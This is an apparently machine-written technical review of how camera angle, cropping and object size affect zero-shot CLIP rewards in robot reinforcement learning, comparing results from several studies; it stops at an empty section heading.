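# How camera angle, cropping and object prominence affect zero-shot CLIP rewards for robots

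## How a CLIP reward turns a camera image into a score

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) so that it collects more reward over time. In robotics, the hard part is often writing the function that computes the reward. A programmer can reward a simulated cart for its height on a hill in one line of code, but it is much harder to define kneeling in terms of joint angles.

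A zero-shot CLIP reward replaces a hand-written reward function with a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, and the reward measures how well the current camera image matches the sentence. "Zero-shot" means that CLIP isn't first trained on the task. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used such rewards to teach a simulated humanoid to kneel and do the splits. The robot's position affects the reward only through the camera image, so the reward also depends on where the camera is placed.

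### From captions to a reward

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a vector of the same length for images and sentences. Training proceeds in batches of N images with their N captions. For every image i and caption j, the program computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ of the two embeddings, which fills an N × N table with the correct pairs on the diagonal. The loss for image i is

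$$-\log \frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(c_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where τ is a scale that CLIP also learns. A second loss does the same for each caption against all the images, and training lowers the average of the two. Matching pairs drift together and mismatched pairs drift apart.

This loss does not measure progress on a task. If the other captions in the batch describe dogs and weddings, CLIP can match a picture of a kitchen drawer to its caption just by recognising a kitchen, so training does little to make it encode whether the drawer is half or fully open. CLIP may learn that distinction anyway, but the training does not guarantee it.

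The reward reuses the cosine. For a physical state s and a goal sentence l, Rocamonde and colleagues define

$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{u}|\,|\mathbf{v}|}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = f(\psi(s))$$

where **u** is the embedding of the sentence l, f is CLIP's image network and ψ turns the state into an image. The symbol ψ looks innocent, but it contains the camera, the lighting and the wall behind the robot. Two laboratories with the same robot, sentence and CLIP model still have different reward functions if they film the robot differently.

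### One frame on its way to the policy

Suppose that a robot arm is opening a drawer and the goal sentence is "The cabinet drawer is fully open". One frame passes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | What a person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state | Arm and drawer occupy some position | The task, the objects present, when an episode ends |
| Camera | The viewpoint (the camera's position and direction) determines which surfaces face the lens | Viewpoint, zoom, whether the camera moves with the robot |
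| Rendering | A simulator or a sensor produces pixels | Textures, colours, lighting, background |
| Crop and resize | Software reduces the frame to a small square | Which part to keep, how to resize it |
| Image encoder | CLIP turns the square into one vector | Which CLIP model, and how large |
| Similarity | A cosine compares that vector with the sentence's vector | The wording, and any correction to the score |
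| Policy update | The learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely | The algorithm, the length of training, which saved policy to keep |

The choices about camera, rendering and crop make up the observation design: everything people decide about what reaches the reward model.

In Bumblebee, a software library that runs pretrained models, the standard CLIP preprocessing crops images by default, which is easy to overlook. It resizes the shorter edge to 224 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224 square. A 640 × 480 camera frame loses an eighth of its width on each side, so a drawer in either strip has no effect on the reward. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, can instead keep the whole frame and pad it with a plain colour, or squash the frame into a square, according to its settings page, *preprocess cfg*.

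The encoder turns the whole picture into a single vector. The drawer, arm, floor and shadows all contribute to it, so the cosine similarity does not measure the drawer separately.

The last step, learning from the scores, makes little use of CLIP. Rocamonde and colleagues' implementation embeds the sentence once, stores the agent's experience in a buffer, scores the images in batches and then runs a standard learning algorithm on the scored experience. The policy does not have to use the camera. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several image-based rewards for robot arms while the policy reads the simulator's internal state, so changing the viewpoint there affects learning only through the reward.

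*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) compares the goal sentence with a set of rival goal sentences, converts the cosines into probabilities, and gives a reward of 1 if the goal's probability exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A background that raises every sentence's score equally does not change these probabilities. However, someone has to choose the rival sentences and the threshold, and the wording still matters. For opening apps on an Android phone, descriptions of the finished state ("Screenshot of [TASK] on Android") worked better than commands ("Open [TASK]").

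### Only differences between scores count

A score of 0.25 is neither good nor bad on its own. Adding a constant c to every reward in an episode of fixed length T raises the total (with rewards discounted by a factor γ per step) by $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) lists two more changes that don't affect which policy is best. The first is multiplying the reward by a positive number. The second is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for some function Φ. In the discounted total along a trajectory, these terms cancel except at the ends.

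The argument about constants fails if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the episode normally ends when the pole falls. Any positive reward, even a meaningless one, would then train the agent to keep the pole up. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early ending for this reason, so that the agent had to learn the task from the CLIP reward itself.

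The scale of the reward also matters more in practice than in theory. Soft Actor-Critic, a common algorithm, adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward, and that bonus can outweigh the differences between CLIP's scores if they appear only in the third decimal place.

So the quantity to watch is how much the score moves when the task progresses, compared with how much it moves for other reasons. Here are some invented scores for the drawer:

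| | Drawer closed | Drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| Grey wall behind | 0.240 | 0.246 |
| Kitchen behind | 0.262 | 0.268 |

Opening the drawer raises the score by 0.006. Changing the background from a wall to a kitchen raises it by 0.022, nearly four times as much, so a closed drawer in front of the kitchen scores higher than an open one in front of the wall. This does no harm if the camera and background stay fixed, because the background's effect is then constant and the robot can still learn from the 0.006 difference. But if the camera is mounted on the robot's wrist, the robot can get a higher reward by turning towards the kitchen than by opening the drawer.

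Some evidence suggests that real embeddings behave a bit like this. Zhou and colleagues took images of five simulated robot tasks from three viewpoints and plotted their CLIP embeddings in two dimensions. The points clustered by viewpoint, not by task. The plot shows which images are close together, but it doesn't measure how much the score for a given sentence would change with viewpoint.

### Goal-baseline regularization

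If much of the image embedding is irrelevant to the task, one can try to remove the irrelevant part. Rocamonde and colleagues do this with a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal: "a humanoid robot" as against "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let **g**, **b** and **s** be the embeddings of goal, baseline and image, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through **b** and **g**. The regularized reward is

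$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}(s) = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\|^2$$

where $\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s}$ is the point on the line closest to **s**, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine. To see what α does in between, split **s** into its closest point **p** on the line and a remainder **q** at right angles to it. The squared distance then becomes

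$$\|\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{g}\|^2+(1-\alpha)^2\|\mathbf{q}\|^2$$

The position along the line keeps its full weight, while the weight of everything off the line is multiplied by $(1-\alpha)^2$. At α = 1, only the position along the line affects the score.

The invented drawer scores are consistent with embeddings in which the background moves the image embedding only at right angles to the line. With such embeddings, setting α = 0.5 reduces the background's effect from 0.022 to about 0.0055, while opening the drawer still adds about 0.0057. At α = 1, the background has no effect and opening the drawer adds slightly less than before.

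This is the favourable case. If pictures of kitchens also lie closer to "open drawer" than to "drawer", the background moves the image along the line, and no value of α removes that effect. The projection can also discard useful information, which is why Rocamonde and colleagues treat α as a setting to tune. Their evidence for regularization is mixed. They report that most intermediate values beat both 0 and 1, and that regularization brought the kneeling reward closer to human labels, especially for small CLIP models. But their successful humanoid policies used α = 0, and on the three humanoid tasks that failed, a small α changed little and larger values made the results worse.

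*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) uses a different correction. It gives the image's match with the goal sentence a weight of 0.7 and subtracts 0.3 times the image's similarity to the first frame of the episode. This rewards the robot for leaving its starting state, but any change in the picture counts, including a change of background. With a moving camera, the correction could well make the kitchen problem worse.

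### Three measures of reward accuracy

Checking a CLIP reward requires comparing it with a true reward, which measures success using the actual positions of objects or a person's judgement. Reward accuracy is how well the CLIP reward separates or orders states the way the true reward does.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of a reward's scores matches the order of task completion in frames from a successful attempt. It is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a reversed order; with four frames, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.8. Zhang and colleagues built a small test of this ordering from six simulated episodes, with frames at 0, 33, 66 and 100 percent completion. Their corrected CLIP score gave a clearly positive reward on 13 of 18 forward steps and on all six direct jumps from start to finish, but it rose at every step in only two of the six episodes. A reward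 can therefore distinguish a finished task from an untouched one and still give poor guidance during the task.

Ranks also don't measure the size of the differences, and frames from successful attempts can't be used to test how the reward handles failures. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) includes failures when testing a different kind of reward, checking whether successful trajectories get a higher average reward than failed ones.

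**EPIC distance.** Gleave and colleagues designed this measure to ignore the harmless changes described above. It first standardises both rewards to cancel constants and potential shaping, then takes their ordinary (Pearson) correlation ρ over a set of test transitions:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. If the true reward is simply 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, Rocamonde and colleagues show that the correlation simplifies to

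$$\rho=\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\,(m_{\text{goal}}-m_{\text{other}})$$

where p is the share of goal states in the test set, σ is the standard deviation of the CLIP scores, and the two m's are the average scores in goal states and in all others.

Both measures depend on the test set, even when the reward function stays the same. With the two grey-wall frames from the drawer example, ρ is 1 and the distance is 0, the values for a perfect reward. With all four frames, ρ drops to 0.26 and the distance rises to 0.61.

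**Success rate of a trained policy.** The most direct check is to train a robot on the CLIP reward and measure how often it succeeds. For the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues count an episode as a success if the robot holds the pose for at least half of the time steps, as judged by one rater, who was also an author. This check takes a lot of resources, and it doesn't separate the quality of the reward from the quality of the learning algorithm. A good reward can fail because the algorithm fails, and a bad reward can still pass. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A when it can, but if A is out of reach it goes to C, the worst state.

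A low EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that equals the true reward in a simulated maze except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On test data from random movement, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, because random movement rarely reaches that spot. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, against −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward itself. When the test data mixed random and expert movement, the distance rose to 0.397, which revealed the difference between the two rewards.

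Training searches for high scores, so it tends to lead the robot to images that a test set lacks. The labelled frames that Rocamonde and colleagues used for EPIC came from policies trained with their largest CLIP model, and may not include the odd poses that a smaller model would have rewarded. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also object to EPIC on theoretical grounds in *STARC*. Gleave's guarantee covers only policies that are optimal for their reward, and a small EPIC distance doesn't limit the worst-case loss when all policies are considered.

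The measures often improve together. Baumli and colleagues found that larger CLIP-style models were more accurate on stored data and also produced better agents, and they saw no reward hacking (behaviour that earns a high reward without doing the intended task) within their training budget. It is harder to predict from one measure how much another will improve. In Rocamonde and colleagues' kneeling task, EPIC distance improved smoothly across four model sizes, but the success rate was 0% for the three smaller models and 100% for the largest.

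## What robot experiments report about cameras, crops and success

Most of the experiments relevant to cameras and crops date from 2022 and 2023. They used CLIP models that are now old, so their success rates are a poor guide to what a current model could do. Their designs still matter because later studies built on them. Only one study changed the camera and then measured how often the trained robot succeeded. In the other studies, researchers chose a view before training or changed it together with several other things.

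### Goal pictures and goal sentences

Franka Kitchen is a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm turns stove knobs and opens cupboards and a microwave. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) used it to test whether CLIP could pick out images of finished tasks. The researchers ran trained policies with varying amounts of random noise, so that some attempts succeeded and others failed, and stored the camera images. CLIP ranked the images by similarity to a goal, and the researchers counted how many of the top 25 showed the task completed.

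The goal could be a picture or a sentence. For pictures, the score that worked best compared changes instead of single images:

$$\cos\big(f(x_t)-f(x_0),\; f(g_1)-f(g_0)\big)$$

Here $x_0$ and $x_t$ are the first and current camera images, $g_0$ and $g_1$ are pictures of the object before and after the task (such as a closed and an open microwave), and $f$ is CLIP's image network. Subtracting the first frame's embedding removes whatever stays constant, which should include much of the background if the camera is fixed.

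These are CLIP's average success rates for the top 25 images:

| Form of the goal | Images from one task | Images from all tasks mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the same kitchen | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Photo from the internet | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Drawing | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| Sentence | 9.8% | 0.0% |

Picking at random from the single-task images would give 11.4%. Only the last row uses a goal sentence, as a zero-shot CLIP reward does, and its result is slightly below chance. The 90.8% comes from comparing images of one kitchen with each other, so it is weak evidence for a reward that matches images to text.

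The sentence average also hides a strange pattern. For one hinged door, 46% of CLIP's top picks were correct, against 5.3% by chance. For the other five tasks, the average was 2.6%, against about 12.6% by chance. A third of the sliding-door images showed success, yet only 4% of the top picks did. A score like that is worse than noise, since it ranks the wrong images above the right ones, and a robot that maximised it could well learn to leave the door alone. (The 0% on mixed data is less damning than it looks. Chance there was only two or three percent, so a random ranking would often have found nothing either.)

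The stove knobs are the most informative case for object prominence, meaning how strongly an object influences the image embedding. A turned knob changes few pixels. With internet photos as goals, CLIP scored only 17.7% and 13.3% on the two knobs, against 77% to 92% on the doors and the microwave. With pictures of the same kitchen as goals, it scored 98% and 100% on the knobs, so the embedding did register a turned knob. The signal was apparently too weak, or too different in form, to be matched when the goal photos showed a different stove.

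Cui and colleagues also trained a policy on stored attempts, using similarity to goal photos from the internet as the reward. The policy reached about 91% of an expert's score, while the stored attempts averaged 81%. Because the test used photos, it doesn't show that a sentence would have worked as the goal.

CLIP beat ResNet50 and MoCo, two image networks trained without language, in the simulated kitchen, but did worse than both on real video. With real frames as goals and clips from a single task, CLIP reached 47.1%, while the other two reached almost 90%. The clips came from Something-Something, a collection of short recordings of everyday actions filmed with hand-held cameras, and people's hands often covered the objects.

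Camera movement alone doesn't explain CLIP's poor result. Subtracting the first frame removes the background only if the background stays still, but ResNet50 and MoCo did well with the same subtraction on the same shaky clips. Either CLIP's embedding is more sensitive to camera movement than theirs, or something else about the clips hurt it. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the hands, lighting, objects and camera all changed together.

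### Poses were easier than spatial relations

A plain CLIP score was enough for some tasks. In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) trained policies directly on the similarity between the camera image and the goal sentence. This worked for a double inverted pendulum, where the agent balances two linked poles on a cart, and the policy did slightly better than one trained on the task's standard reward. They attribute the difference to chance, and suspect that the standard reward was better suited to a policy that reads positions than to one that learns from images.

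The same score failed on three tasks with a simulated robot arm: pushing one puck close to another, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing the yellow block to the right of the red one. In a sequence of still images, the similarity to "yellow object close to a blue object" rose as a blue object approached a yellow one, but fell in the last image, where they were closest. A robot trained on such a reward would score higher by stopping just short of the goal than by reaching it.

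Mahmoudieh and colleagues attribute their three failures to CLIP's inability to tell spatial relations apart. The failures fit that explanation, since "on top of" and "to the right of" describe different arrangements of the same two blocks. They didn't test whether a different camera would have helped the plain score, so a poor view could also have contributed.

Rocamonde and colleagues found a similar limit with their humanoid. They tried eight poses, using the camera and colours they had chosen for the purpose. The robot's success rate was 100% for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for "hands on hips", and 0% for "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg".

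The last of these may be physically impossible because the simulated robot has round feet. The other two look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP couldn't detect such small differences in pose. Changing the prompts and training settings made no major difference. The researchers don't report testing a closer view of the arms, so it's unclear whether CLIP lacked the concept of crossed arms or the arms were just too small in the picture.

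Cui and colleagues had already described this boundary in general terms. They think the method suits tasks where success visibly changes an object's appearance, but not tasks where success depends on the object's location. Opening a microwave changes how it looks, for example, but a block looks much the same wherever it is on the table. This is a serious restriction for robot arms, because much of their work is moving objects to particular places.

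### Moving the camera

The humanoid experiment also contains the one camera test with success rates. In the simulator's standard set-up, the camera travels with the robot. Rocamonde and colleagues replaced it with a fixed camera that points at the robot and tilts slightly downwards, because the original camera "can make some of our tasks impossible to evaluate". They also recoloured the robot and the background to look more realistic. The success rates for kneeling were:

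| | Original textures | New textures |
|---|---|---|
| Original camera | 36% | 91% |
| New camera | Not reported | 100% |

Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that the textures were critical and that the camera helped a little, and on their project page they also call the texture change the most important one. Their results support the claim about textures better than the claim about the camera. With the camera unchanged, new textures added 55 points. The new camera then added 9 points and brought the score to its maximum, so the test could not have shown a larger effect.

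No result is given for the new camera with the old textures, which would show which change helped more. A result of 36% would mean that the new camera didn't help without the new textures, while anything above 91% would mean that the camera helped more than the textures. The textures seem more likely to be the stronger change, because they also helped in a second task, MountainCar, where a car has to reach the top of a hill. Training on the CLIP reward failed there with the standard, schematic graphics. After the researchers added realistic textures to the hill and the car, it reached 100% success at most strengths of goal-baseline regularization.

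The camera change also combined a fixed camera with a new position and angle. Fixing the camera could matter by itself, because it stops the robot from changing the score by changing the background. If the rater judged recordings from the same camera that supplied the reward images, a better view could have affected the rater's judgement as well as the training.

The 91% result is moderate evidence against the claim that CLIP rewards worked only from favourable angles. The robot learned to kneel with the camera that came with the simulator, but that camera follows the robot and keeps it in the picture, so the view isn't a bad one. Kneeling is also a pose of the whole body, so the experiment doesn't show whether CLIP rewards would work for tasks involving a drawer handle or a small cube on a table.

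Other studies found that the score depends on the camera's viewpoint, but they didn't measure how learning from different viewpoints affects a robot's success. Cui and colleagues plotted the similarity score for the same simulated microwave openings from different viewpoints and found that the curves differed. They recommend averaging over several views where possible. *RMTL* (2026) does this with six fixed cameras around a robot arm and uses the average score as the reward. The vision-language model's scores for the same instant differed substantially between cameras, and in two example episodes the average was smoother than the score from any single camera. When Zhou and colleagues switched cameras every five steps during a correct performance, the raw score fluctuated drastically.

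Mahmoudieh and colleagues went furthest in fitting the camera to the task. After the plain score failed on the blocks, they built a second reward in several steps:

1. The robot arm moves at random while cameras record the scene.
2. For each object name, such as "red block", a technique called Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affect CLIP's match with that name. The brightest point serves as the object's position.
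3. Simple rules turn positions into captions. If the first object's horizontal coordinate is smaller than the second's, the caption puts it "on the left of" the second.
4. A new model, with the same kind of training as CLIP, learns from these images and captions.
5. During reinforcement learning, the robot gets a reward of 1 if the goal sentence matches the image better than a set of wrong sentences does, and 0 otherwise.

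In step 3, the rules for "left", "right", "above", "below" and "between" need a front camera, and the rules for "in front of" and "behind" need a camera on the left side. For "close to" and "inside of", the researchers used a front camera tilted 45 degrees towards the ground, because a level camera shows closeness in only one horizontal direction and a container would hide an object inside it.

This second reward did as well as one computed from the objects' true positions on all three arm tasks, averaged over three training runs each. The result doesn't show whether the extra camera views helped, because the method also added object positions, captions, further training and a yes-or-no reward, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues didn't compare it with a single-view version. The arm and blocks also moved only within a plane, which makes it much easier for one camera to show everything relevant.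 Although they call the reward zero-shot, it isn't in the sense used here, because the new model learns from images of the robot's own surroundings.

The heatmaps show that CLIP could find the red and yellow blocks, which a standard object detector, Mask R-CNN, missed from both near and far. CLIP's image network therefore contained information about where objects were, but that information didn't reach the plain similarity score in a usable form.

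### Clear views did not rescue the baseline

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a good view is not enough for a CLIP reward to work well. The paper compared its own method with others, including a CLIP reward, on three tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm: opening a drawer, sweeping a cube into a hole and pushing a football into a goal. Its method shows pairs of images to a large vision-language model, usually Gemini-Pro, asks which image is closer to the goal, and trains a reward network on the answers.

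They moved the camera so that the target object was clearly visible near the centre of the image, started the gripper close to the object, and made the robot transparent in the reward images so that it couldn't block the view. Cui and colleagues had recommended something similar two years earlier, after finding that they often had to remove the arm from the picture because their score was very sensitive to anything covering the object. Removing the arm takes a rendering option in a simulator, but with a real robot, software has to paint over it.

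Even so, policies trained with the CLIP reward solved only CartPole, the easiest of the seven tasks in the study. They struggled with all three MetaWorld tasks and with three tasks involving cloth, rope and water. All the policies read positions from the simulator and used the same learning settings, so only the reward differed between methods.

The images were apparently good enough, because Gemini's comparisons of the same kind of images led to successful policies. This suggests that the CLIP score was the weak part. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the reward network for the MetaWorld tasks learned from up to 20,000 Gemini comparisons per task and could average out many of their errors, while the CLIP reward used each noisy score directly. Larger models also don't always do better. In Zhang and colleagues' small ordering test, the corrected CLIP score got one more step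 right than the best method based on written image descriptions.

Making the robot transparent may have made learning harder in one respect. While the gripper approaches the drawer, nothing in the picture changes, so the score can't reward the approach. The first useful signal comes when the drawer moves. Starting the gripper near the object shortens the period without a signal, which may be why the two changes work well together. Wang and colleagues didn't test them separately, so the size of each effect is unknown.

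The size of the CLIP model also mattered, perhaps more than anything in the scene. In Rocamonde and colleagues' kneeling experiments, described earlier, the three smaller models ended at 0% success even with the new camera and textures. The largest model reached 36% with the original ones. At least for this pose, using the largest model helped more than improving the view. Wang and colleagues don't specify which CLIP model they used, so it's unclear whether their robot would have opened the drawer with the largest one.

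### Two laboratories, two results for the same baseline

A year later, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the CLIP baseline on the same three MetaWorld tasks. Luu and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' CLIP code, kept the same goal sentences ("The drawer is opened."), and again removed the robot from the images, but they report that CLIP did better than in the earlier study. They describe its signal as useful but unreliable, with success rates that often fluctuated during training.

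They give no reason for the improvement. The two set-ups differ in a few ways that could matter:

- Luu and colleagues rendered the images at 224 × 224 pixels, so the standard preprocessing had nothing to cut off. Wang and colleagues don't state their image size.
- The later study built its training program on different code for learning from ratings, with its own settings.
- The earlier results average five training runs and the later ones three, with only ten test episodes per evaluation. With so few runs, one lucky policy can raise the average noticeably.

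The view could explain the difference, but so could ordinary variation. Variation deserves some weight because another result moved in the opposite direction in the repeat. Luu and colleagues got lower success on the football task with Wang and colleagues' method than Wang and colleagues had reported. Both groups show the CLIP results as learning curves without exact figures, so the size of the discrepancy is hard to judge. Anyone who cites the earlier study as proof that CLIP can't handle tabletop tasks should also mention the later one.

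Luu and colleagues also tried the CLIP reward in ALFRED, a simulated household where the agent moves through a kitchen and picks up, cools or cleans objects. The camera shows the agent's own view, so the whole image changes whenever the agent looks in a new direction. Their own method, which uses Gemini to rate behaviour as bad, average or good, clearly outperformed the CLIP reward.

The moving camera may have hurt CLIP, but these results can't establish it because the wording of the goals changed too. The goals were instructions such as "Pick up the spoon from the counter", sometimes with a whole series of actions in one text. Baumli and colleagues had found that descriptions of a finished state worked better than commands, and a single frame can hardly show that an egg went into the fridge and came out again. The study also included trials with a real robot arm, but without a CLIP reward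 for comparison.

### Cropping

The closest these studies come to a crop test is a set of plots by Cui and colleagues. The plots track the similarity score against goal images over time in real recordings of a robot opening two refrigerator doors, a microwave, a cabinet, an oven and a drawer. They report that the score was sensitive to how they cropped the images and to the arm covering the object. The plots are examples, with no average over many recordings and no success rate, so they show that cropping can change the score but not how often it makes the reward better or worse.

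*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cropped for a purely practical reason, to match the format of its model's training videos. Despite the method's name, its main model is S3D, a network that learned from instructional videos of people. The method scores whole videos instead of single frames. At the end of each attempt, the program reduces 128 frames to 32, cuts a central square of 250 × 250 pixels from each, and compares the resulting video with a sentence or a demonstration video. Sontakke and colleagues didn't test the method without the crop.

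They tested the sentence version on closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button in MetaWorld. Before any further training on the true reward, it earned more than twice as much true reward as two methods that imitate a demonstration. However, they used the true reward to choose the best saved policy, which a user with only a sentence couldn't do. Wang and colleagues later found that the sentence version performed poorly on their three tasks, which were different.

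Sontakke and colleagues also replaced S3D with a single-image CLIP model, which scored only the last frame of each attempt against the goal sentence. They found no useful signal in the scores, and they attribute this to the lack of motion information in a still image. That may be right for some tasks, but not for all, because the humanoid learned to kneel from still images. The humanoid got a score at every step, while this test gave one score per attempt. An agent that rarely succeeds by accident learns slowly from one score per attempt, even if the score is accurate. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the crop or the camera.

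A brief literature search found no reaching or manipulation study that directly compared cropped and uncropped images, though one may exist. The experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could record successful and failed attempts, score the same frames with and without the crop, and check both sets of scores against the true positions. This part needs no robot training. They could then train policies on each reward, keeping the camera, textures and CLIP model the same.

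Without such a comparison, this literature doesn't directly support the claim that CLIP rewards for robot arms depended on close crops. The successes don't refute it either, because the clearest ones involve a humanoid and a pendulum, which are already the main subject of the picture.

### The experiments side by side

In this table, "none described" means that the researchers mention no deliberate crop. The standard preprocessing may still have cut something off.

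| Study | Task | Camera | Crop | Other changes to the image | Tested separately? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Simulated kitchen, sentence goals | Simulated view | None described | None described | No | 9.8% of top images correct, against 11.4% by chance |
| Cui and colleagues | Real recordings of doors and a drawer, picture goals | Real camera | Several crops | Arm sometimes covers the object | In example plots only | Score changes with crop and occlusion |
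| Mahmoudieh and colleagues, plain score | Pendulum; pushing, stacking and placing | Not varied | None described | None described | No | Works for the pendulum, fails on the other three |
| Mahmoudieh and colleagues, full method | Pushing, stacking and placing | Front, left or tilted 45 degrees, depending on the relation | None described | None; heatmaps supply captions for further training | No | As good as a reward from true positions |
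| Rocamonde and colleagues | Humanoid kneeling | Original, then fixed and tilted down | None described | More realistic textures | Textures yes; camera only with new textures | 36%, then 91% with textures, then 100% with both |
| Rocamonde and colleagues | MountainCar | Not varied | None described | More realistic textures | Yes | Fails without textures; 100% with them at most settings |
| Sontakke and colleagues, S3D | Drawer, door and button, sentence goals | Third-person view | Central 250 × 250 pixels | 32 frames per video | No | More than twice the true reward of two imitation methods |
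| Sontakke and colleagues, CLIP | Simulated robot task, sentence goal | Not varied | None described | Last frame only | No | No useful signal |
| Wang and colleagues, CLIP baseline | Drawer, cube and football | Target near the centre | None described | Transparent robot; gripper starts near the object | No | Struggles on all three |
| Luu and colleagues, CLIP baseline | Drawer, cube and football | Simulated view, 224 × 224 pixels | None described | Robot removed | No | Better than in the earlier study, but unstable |

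## Object size, position in the frame and cropping

Without a robot study that compares cropped and uncropped images, the best guide to cropping is how CLIP processes an image. Researchers have also measured how object size and position affect CLIP on ordinary photographs. Those results help, although recognising a dog in a photo is easier than telling whether a peg is halfway into a hole.

### From a camera frame to one vector

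ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into squares called patches and processes them together. It turns a 640 × 480 camera frame into an embedding in five steps:

1. The standard preprocessing reduces the frame to 224 × 224 pixels. An object that was 15 pixels wide is now 7 pixels wide.
2. The network divides the square into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels on a side.
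3. It converts the 3,072 colour values in each patch into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's place in the grid.
4. An extra vector, called the class token, joins the 49 patch vectors. In each of 12 layers, an operation called attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all of them. The weights depend on the content, so some patches count for more than others.
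5. After the last layer, the network keeps only the class token and converts it into the 512 numbers of the embedding.

The last step is a form of pooling, which reduces many vectors to one. The cosine similarity never uses the 49 patch vectors directly.

A small object can lose influence at several of these steps. Shrinking the frame blends the object's edges with whatever is next to them. If the object is smaller than a patch, a single vector encodes both the object and the table around it. That vector is then only one of 49 that can influence the class token.

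Padding the frame instead of cropping it keeps everything in view but makes each object smaller. Chickering, Li and Chen (2025), in *QLIP*, give the example of a question about one person in a wide photograph. A central crop cuts the person out, while padding leaves them too small to give the model a useful signal.

### A 2 cm peg

In one *Reward-Zero* test, a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole. Zhang and colleagues report that the peg is about 2 cm in size and covers about 7 pixels of CLIP's input, so it fits inside a single ViT-B/32 patch. At that scale of 3.5 pixels per centimetre, the 224-pixel-wide input shows a view 64 cm wide.

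At that scale, one patch covers about 9 × 9 cm of the scene. If the visible part of the peg is a 2 cm square, it fills 49 of the patch's 1,024 pixels, or just under 5%. Its pixel share (the fraction of the whole input image it covers) is about 0.1%. The reward needs to detect an even smaller change, since pushing the peg one centimetre deeper hides a strip of about 3.5 × 7 pixels.

If the software crops the view to a square 16 cm wide before resizing it, each centimetre spans 14 pixels and the peg is 28 pixels across. The peg's width and height both grow by a factor of 4, so its share of the pixels grows by a factor of 16, to about 1.6%. One centimetre of insertion then changes a strip of 14 × 28 pixels.

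Even after this crop, the peg is slightly narrower than a 32-pixel patch. The choice of CLIP model therefore matters too, because some models use smaller patches or a larger input image. The table gives the width of the peg in patches:

| CLIP model | Input size | Patch size | 64 cm view | 16 cm crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 224 pixels | 32 pixels | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 pixels | 16 pixels | 0.44 | 1.75 |
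| ViT-L/14 | 224 pixels | 14 pixels | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| ViT-L/14, high resolution | 336 pixels | 14 pixels | 0.75 | 3.00 |

The peg is about 3.4 times as many patches wide in the last model as in the first, nearly as large an increase as cropping gives. Someone who can't crop could get part of the benefit by switching models.

It isn't known how many patches a CLIP reward needs. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measured something similar for recent models that answer in text, such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. They measured an object's width in visual tokens, the units into which these models divide an image. Some models could find half of the objects in a test picture at a width of less than 0.3 tokens, while the weakest needed 1.28 tokens. For ViT-B/32, the uncropped peg would be near or below the bottom of that range, but the comparison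 is rough because finding an object is a different task from scoring its position.

### Enlarging an image and adding detail

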